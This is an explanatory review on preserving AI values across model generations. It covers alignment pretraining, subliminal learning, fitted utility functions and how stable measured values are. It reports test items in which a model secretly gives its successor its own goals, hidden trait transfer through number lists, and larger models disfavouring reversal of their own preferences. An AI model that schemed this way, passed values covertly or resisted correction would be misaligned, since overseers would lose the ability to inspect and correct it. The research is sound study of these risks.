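Developers can add descriptions of good behaviour to the text used in pretraining, the stage in which a new model first learns language. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects how models behave later. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, whose training text differed in its content about AI. Two learned from extra documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems behaving either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

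Each test question offered a choice between two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the model's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
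| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

For each question in the first column, the added documents included about 2,800 on similar scenarios, so the model could have learned specific answers. The questions in the second column had no such documents, so their results are better evidence that the good examples changed the model's general behaviour.

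All four models then went through the same post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read about well-behaved AI, so the disposition survived post-training. However, the model that had read about badly behaved AI ended up less misaligned than the one that had read ordinary text, so post-training didn't simply preserve the earlier dispositions.

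The documents also worked when they were added late. Adding them only in the last 1% of pretraining led to a rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. A company could therefore add them to an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

The test of whether the disposition survived post-training wasn't very demanding, because the safety examples used in that training mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic requests, while the test questions concerned deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. Training directly against the earlier disposition might have removed it. Tice and colleagues also found that the good documents didn't protect models against emergent misalignment after narrow training on bad outputs. The answer a model chooses to a short question may not predict what it would do if it had a real successor to design.

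### When one model trains the next

AI systems already help build other models. Tice and colleagues, for example, used six language models to write nearly 15 million documents. Developers can check such text for unwanted values, but those values may pass to the new model even if no reader could find them in the text.

Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a student model on the numbers. The student sometimes develops a preference for cats as well, although its training data never mentions them.

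Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. If they do, then under suitable conditions any training that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's also moves its weights towards the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a related account, in which the instruction to love cats acts like a direction added to the teacher's activations, and the student learns a similar direction. The same direction could represent something else in a different network.

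Tests between different models mostly fit this explanation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found no transfer between a Qwen model and an OLMo model in either direction. After training on numbers generated by a Qwen teacher with a preference for tigers, the OLMo student favoured tigers 6.2% of the time, down from 11.3% before. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested whether a teacher could pass on the skill of counting letters through its answers to unrelated instructions. A student with the same base model improved from about 27% to as much as 59.8%, while a student with a different base model stayed at just under 10%.

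In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary for subliminal learning. They used small models with public training histories, which let them vary one thing at a time. They counted a run as a success if the student preferred the chosen animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise among successful runs |
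|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The last four percentages are above chance, but the effects are small, and the medians leave out all failed runs. The models are also tiny by current standards. The first four rows are for a version of Pythia with 160 million parameters.

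Part of the signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. In Pythia models, 40–92% of the transfer remained, compared with only 5–36% in OLMo models.

The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the network. Tang and colleagues also produced the effect without LoRA, by fine-tuning all of a model's weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

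Richer text can transfer preferences more widely than numbers can. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), preferences can transfer between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions. Changing the base model therefore reduces the risk of hidden transfer but doesn't remove it.

Subliminal learning would be an unreliable way to pass on good values deliberately. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student may acquire a trait related to the teacher's rather than the same one. If this happened in every generation, a value could drift a long way. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) adds that most experiments use teachers that like something, so they can't show whether the student has learned to like it or has only become more likely to mention it. This difference would matter for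 a value such as honesty, because a model could mention honesty more often without being more honest.

### Translating a direction

Developers who want to keep a direction from an old network can try to translate it. They run the same texts through both networks and look for the matrix M that best turns new embeddings into old ones, by minimising

Σ |M e_new(t) − e_old(t)|², summed over all texts t.

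If the old reward for a text was w · e_old, the new reward is w · (M e_new), so the translated direction is Mᵀw.

Suppose the old network stores (clarity, warmth) and the new one stores (2 × warmth, clarity). If M is fitted on varied texts, it takes clarity from the second number and warmth from half the first. Iris's weights (1, 0) then become (0, 1), which still reward clarity. But if clarity and warmth were equal in every text, a matrix that confused the two would fit just as well. It would turn Iris's weights into (0.5, 0), which reward warmth. The features that people's values depend on therefore need to vary separately across the texts, and developers may not know all of these features.

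Few studies have tested such maps directly on values. The failed transfers between Qwen and OLMo don't show whether a map would work, because nobody fitted one between the two networks. Liu and colleagues found that similarities between values followed much the same pattern in all the models they trained, which would help a map work. But Gröger and colleagues found little evidence that the overall shapes of different models' representations converge, and a single matrix may not be able to match two different shapes.

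A safer option is to use labelled examples to find the direction again in the new network. Only the examples carry over, so this method still depends on human judgements.

### Would larger models reach the same values anyway?

If capable models all arrived at the same values, developers might have less to carry over. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found some convergence of this kind. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and made them choose one from each pair. They then fitted a utility to each outcome x, with a mean μ and a variance σ²:

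P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the same role as the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that utility functions fit the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. More capable models also had more similar utilities, which the researchers suspect is because the models learned from overlapping text.

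Two models can agree on values that most people would reject. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life. If another model learned the same bias from the same text, the two would agree perfectly.

Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed. That could make a successor's values harder to correct, though Mazeika and colleagues note that the result doesn't show models actively resisting change.

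Later studies question how much these utilities mean. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of lives from different countries, but let the model answer that they were equally valuable. The model's ratings became more uniform, and the ranking of countries returned when the neutral answer was removed. At least some of the apparent bias therefore comes from forcing the model to choose.

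In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found that one ranking often isn't enough even for a single model. They asked seven open models repeated questions, including which of two people a runaway car should hit. One model chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete. Their formal test rules out a single ranking only if the noise is the same for every item, whereas Mazeika and colleagues let it vary. But varying the noise can't explain this loop, because Mazeika and colleagues' formula always makes the outcome with the higher mean more likely to be chosen.

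Chawla and colleagues instead treat each model as a mixture of rankings. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 to almost 5. Mixtures complicate any claim that models converge. If one model uses ranking X 70% of the time and ranking Y otherwise, and another does the reverse, their most common answers differ wherever X and Y do, even though both models contain the same two rankings. Two models can also agree on average while containing different rankings.

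The preferences may also have little influence on what models do. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of seven models' new choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was the best submitted. Judges preferred work done for an outcome the model had ranked highly over work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better work 76.8% of the time.

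The models took some account of the sponsor, since their work got worse when the money would go to something plainly harmful. Mazeika and colleagues had found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in over 60% of open-ended questions, and took this as a sign that utilities guide decisions. But those questions asked the models what they would choose, and a successor could answer all such questions as its predecessor did and still behave differently when it had work to do.

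## How could one test that a representation has stayed the same?

The most informative test would be to refit the representation on the new model, check that it still ranks the same options in the same order, then describe those options using new concepts and ask people to judge them again. Researchers have tried parts of this, mostly by measuring whether a language model's answers to a values questionnaire change with the conversation.

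### Three measures of stability

Psychologists who follow people's values over time use three main measures, and the 12-year panel study *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* reports all of them. Mean-level change is the change in a group's average score on a value. Rank-order stability measures whether people stay in the same order when ranked by their scores on one value, for instance whether the person who cared most about tradition still does. Ipsative stability measures whether a person's own values stay in the same order of importance.

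The last two are rank correlations. For n items without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the change in an item's rank. In this invented example, three people score three values twice.

| | Benevolence | Security | Tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 5 → 5 | 3 → 3 | 1 → 4 |
| Omar | 6 → 6 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 5 |
| Lena | 4 → 4 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 6 |

The average for tradition rises from 2 to 5. Lena still scores highest on it, then Omar, then Iris, so every d is 0 and rank-order stability is 1, as it is for the other two values. But Iris now ranks tradition second and security third, the reverse of before, so Σd² = 2 and her ipsative stability is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Omar and Lena also get 0.5. Rank-order stability alone would not show that all three people have reordered their values.

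The opposite can happen too. If Iris's benevolence rose from 5 to 6, Omar's fell from 6 to 5, and nothing else changed, both would rank their own values in the same order as before and the average would stay at 5. But rank-order stability for benevolence would fall to 0.5.

Neither correlation detects shrinking differences. If every score moved halfway towards the middle of the scale, both would stay at 1. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports a similar shrinkage in Qwen models, with later and larger models expressing values in tighter clusters than earlier ones. Its evidence is a two-dimensional map of ten values, and such maps can distort distances.

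All three measures also concern scores for named values, but invariance is about how options are ranked. If Iris changed her mind about what counts as clear, she could still give clarity the same score but reverse her ranking of two explanations.

### Models that play characters

*Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) applied these measures to 21 language models. Each model played 60 characters from Tolkien's books or 50 real people. It chatted with another copy of itself about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess, then answered Schwartz's questionnaire in character. Since the topics had nothing to do with values, the characters should have kept their order.

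Rank-order stability was weak even in the best model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, at 0.43 for the Tolkien characters and 0.50 for the real people. In two studies of humans, it was 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28. Kovač and colleagues point out that this comparison favours the models, because growing up should change a person's values more than a conversation about chess.

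Models that played no character did better on the ipsative measure. Mixtral reached 0.84, compared with 0.66 and 0.59 in the two human studies. When it did play characters, lengthening the conversation from 3 to 43 messages reduced rank-order stability from 0.42 to about 0.16 but hardly changed ipsative stability. The characters were drifting towards the same set of priorities.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. On the *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*, from the same research group (Flowers Team), Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Llama-3.3-70B both score 0.81 for rank-order stability, while others remain close to zero, including phi-4 at 0.10. The scores aren't directly comparable with the 2024 results because the leaderboard uses new characters and longer, more varied conversations. The new test is probably harder, since Mixtral itself scores only 0.28 on it. The leaderboard includes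 no models from after the first half of 2025.

A high score doesn't guarantee that the questionnaire measures the same thing in a model as in people. Flowers Team also checks whether each model's answers group together as Schwartz's theory predicts. An acceptable fit is usually at least 0.90, but the best model on the list reaches only 0.845.

Stable answers may also be a poor guide to behaviour. In the 2024 study, characters with higher benevolence scores gave more coins to a beggar, but the correlation was below 0.3 even for the most stable models. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) found that answers and behaviour can move in opposite directions. During conversations with patients played by GPT 5.4, the patients' own questionnaire scores rose while observers' scores fell.

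### Drift in a society of agents

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, followed 1,238 agents through about six conversations each. They based the agents on real respondents to the World Values Survey and assigned each a position on the survey's two axes, traditional to secular-rational and survival to self-expression. The agents debated in pairs on topics such as water limits for farmers, and each carried a written summary of its earlier conversations into the next.

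A judge model placed each agent on both axes, first for its first two conversations and then for its whole history. Under the strict criterion, "balanced" is different from either end of an axis, while under the lenient one it is compatible with both.

| Model | Showed assigned values at the start (strict) | Drifted (strict) | Drifted (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
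| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

Several features of the design lower the measured drift. The judge gave both ratings in a single reply after reading everything the agent had said, including the first two conversations, which make up about a third of an average agent's history. The agents' instructions also described values as "deeply ingrained" and needing time and repeated engagement to change. A stricter design would have separate judges rate the first two and last two conversations without knowing which pair they were rating.

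The ratings are also rough. Agreement between the judge and two human raters was 0.41, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Atif and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as approximate and put more weight on the contrast between frequent failures at the start and rare drift afterwards.

Low drift therefore isn't enough, because an agent that should have been secular but defended tradition from beginning to end counts as stable. The share of agents in the traditional and survival corner was 10.3% as assigned, but between 18.4% and 39.2% at the end. Atif and colleagues attribute this distortion to repeated interactions, but they measured so little drift that most of the distortion must have been there from the first two conversations.

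### When the task changes

Most chatbots have no assigned character, but they usually have a task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 50. The models chose while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The researchers then fitted a utility to each outcome, as Mazeika and colleagues had done.

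A high average correlation between rankings can hide changes in individual outcomes. The rankings from different tasks had an average correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of the settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, but in none of them when writing a news article.

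A correlation over a long list can hide a change in one part of it. Suppose seven of the 50 outcomes are the prevention of one death in each of seven regions, and they sit next to each other in the ranking. If a model reversed their order, the sum of squared rank differences would be 112, and the Spearman correlation over all 50 outcomes would still be 0.995. A test should therefore also compare rankings within each kind of outcome.

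Trhlik and colleagues also compared exchange rates, meaning how much of one outcome a model would trade for another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. On average, the rates in two settings differed by a factor of 1.55.

The exchange rate between two outcomes can change even when the preference between them doesn't. Choices determine utilities only up to an added constant, so the researchers set the utility of "no change" to zero. Suppose A is worth 2 and B is worth 1, so the exchange rate, A's utility divided by B's, is 2. If a task makes "no change" half a point more attractive, A and B become worth 1.5 and 0.5, and the rate rises to 3, although the difference between A and B is still 1 point.

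A test also has to compare any change with ordinary noise. In a related experiment, Llama-3.3-70B ranked countries on traits such as culture and democracy. Changing the task made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing the randomness setting.

### When the measuring instrument changes

An apparent change in values can come from how they were measured. Psychologists test questionnaires for measurement invariance for this reason, and language models can be sensitive to details that few people would notice. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT scored lower on benevolence when the questions were formatted as C++ code instead of chat. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* reports that reordering the questions alone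 can shift a model's personality scores considerably.

Measurements inside a network have the same problem. Eldagla and colleagues compared the direction that a whole population shares with directions for eleven named concepts, and interpreted cosines of only about 0.03 to 0.08. When two language models wrote texts for the same concepts, the resulting directions had an average cosine of only 0.67, as the first section reported. Changing the model that wrote the texts therefore changed the directions by far more than the alignments being measured.

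The measured alignments still carry some information. If the shared direction has a cosine of 0.08 with one writer's version of a concept, its cosine with the other writer's version could be anywhere from −0.69 to 0.80. But if the difference between the two versions were unrelated to the shared direction, the second cosine would usually be between 0.04 and 0.07 in 4,096 dimensions. In practice, the concepts stayed in the same order when the writer changed, but diversity no longer stood out from chance. The sign of the result for repetition is unreliable because the two writers' directions for it were somewhat opposed.

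A company could easily make this mistake when it replaces a model. If the old chatbot wrote the contrasting texts for the first measurement and the new one wrote them for the second, the concept directions could change even if the network under study did not. Eldagla and colleagues recommend using the same model to write the texts each time or averaging over several models.

### A test for changed concepts

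None of these studies changes the concepts people use to describe the options. The following test does, and it is this reference's own combination of the methods above. Suppose a company is replacing a chatbot after people have learned that a system's explanation of its reasoning can be clear but inaccurate about how the system reached its answer.

1. Ask people to choose between pairs of explanations, and ask them about the same pairs again a few weeks later. The share of choices they repeat is their retest agreement.
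2. Fit one reward function to their first set of choices using the old model's embeddings, and another to the same choices using the new model's.
3. Have both predict choices on new pairs, and compare the resulting rankings. Comparing weights or directions wouldn't help, because different axes can produce the same rewards.
4. Describe the same explanations in the new concepts, stating whether each one is faithful. Include some pairs that differ in faithfulness and some that don't.
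5. Explain the new distinction to the people and collect fresh choices on the redescribed pairs.
6. Check how well the new model's reward function predicts those choices, without fitting it again.

Someone who hasn't seen the original descriptions could also translate the new ones back, much as de Blanc's method sends states to a new model and back. If the result doesn't match the original, the redescription has changed the situation itself.

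Retest agreement serves as a cautious ceiling on a model's accuracy. A model can't be expected to predict choices that people don't repeat, but it could still score above the retest rate. Suppose people repeat 80% of their choices, and their errors on the two occasions are independent. A model that always predicted each person's more usual answer would be right between 80% and 89% of the time. The figure is 80% if people are perfectly consistent on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, and 89% if they are equally unreliable on every pair.

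If the interval between the two rounds is too short, people may remember their answers, but over several years their values may really change. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* reports correlations of 0.54 to 0.67 for openness to change among German adults measured about three and a half years apart. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) reports that, among 2,875 Australians followed for two years, the values people considered more important tended to be more stable. Different values may therefore need different ceilings.

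### An invented result

Suppose the test produced these invented results. When retested, people make the same choice 80% of the time. The old model correctly predicts 72% of their choices on familiar pairs. The new model correctly predicts 70% on familiar pairs but only 55% on redescribed ones, where guessing would get 50%.

With 400 independent choices in each set, chance could easily explain the gap between 0.72 and 0.70, but not the gap between 0.70 and 0.55. Still, the models that scored 0.72 and 0.70 may not rank things alike. They could agree with each other on anywhere from 42% to 98% of the pairs, depending on how many mistakes they share. Only a direct comparison of their predictions can narrow that range.

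The low score on redescribed pairs has several possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| People find the redescribed pairs hard to judge | Ask about those pairs twice | Retest agreement on them is also low |
| Hearing the explanation shifted people's priorities | Give half the people an unrelated text instead, then ask everyone about pairs that don't differ in faithfulness | Only those who heard the explanation change their choices |
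| The new wording confuses the model | Score separately the redescribed pairs that don't differ in faithfulness | Accuracy is low on these too |
| The problem isn't specific to the new model | Test the old model on the redescribed pairs | It also scores about 0.55 |
| The original choices never showed which meaning people cared about | Refit the new model using some of the fresh choices | Accuracy recovers on the remaining redescribed pairs |

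The second control matters because the explanation can influence people. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study with 200 participants, found that talking to a language model temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. A fixed text would be safer than a chatbot for introducing the new distinction. Asking again a few weeks later would help separate a temporary effect from a lasting change of mind.

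The last control distinguishes two failures that need different remedies. If a few fresh choices bring the score back to about 0.70, the new model can represent what people want, but the old judgements didn't determine it, just as Iris's didn't distinguish clarity from faithfulness. The company needs to ask people more questions. If the score stays low after refitting with plenty of fresh choices, and people answer the redescribed pairs consistently, the embeddings probably lack a usable feature for faithfulness, which more questions about the same pairs wouldn't fix.

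Several explanations can be true at once. For example, if people's retest agreement on the redescribed pairs were 0.60, some of the fall would come from their uncertainty. The new model could also have lost something, because its 0.55 would still be below that lower ceiling.

### Concepts that people cannot judge yet

The test depends on people being able to understand the new concepts well enough to judge them. In 1800, people had views about death and duties to the dying, but no tester could have asked them whether someone whose brain has stopped working is dead if a machine keeps their heart beating. An AI system may form concepts just as far from ours, and testers can't redescribe a situation using concepts they don't have.

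A system might explain an unfamiliar concept in familiar terms, and a model would pass the test if it predicted how people judged the explanation. But the explanation could leave out the feature that would have changed their minds. People might still give the same answer every time, which would make the test look reliable. For example, a diner who doesn't know that a dish contains toxic lead acetate might praise it twice, and a model that predicted this would pass.
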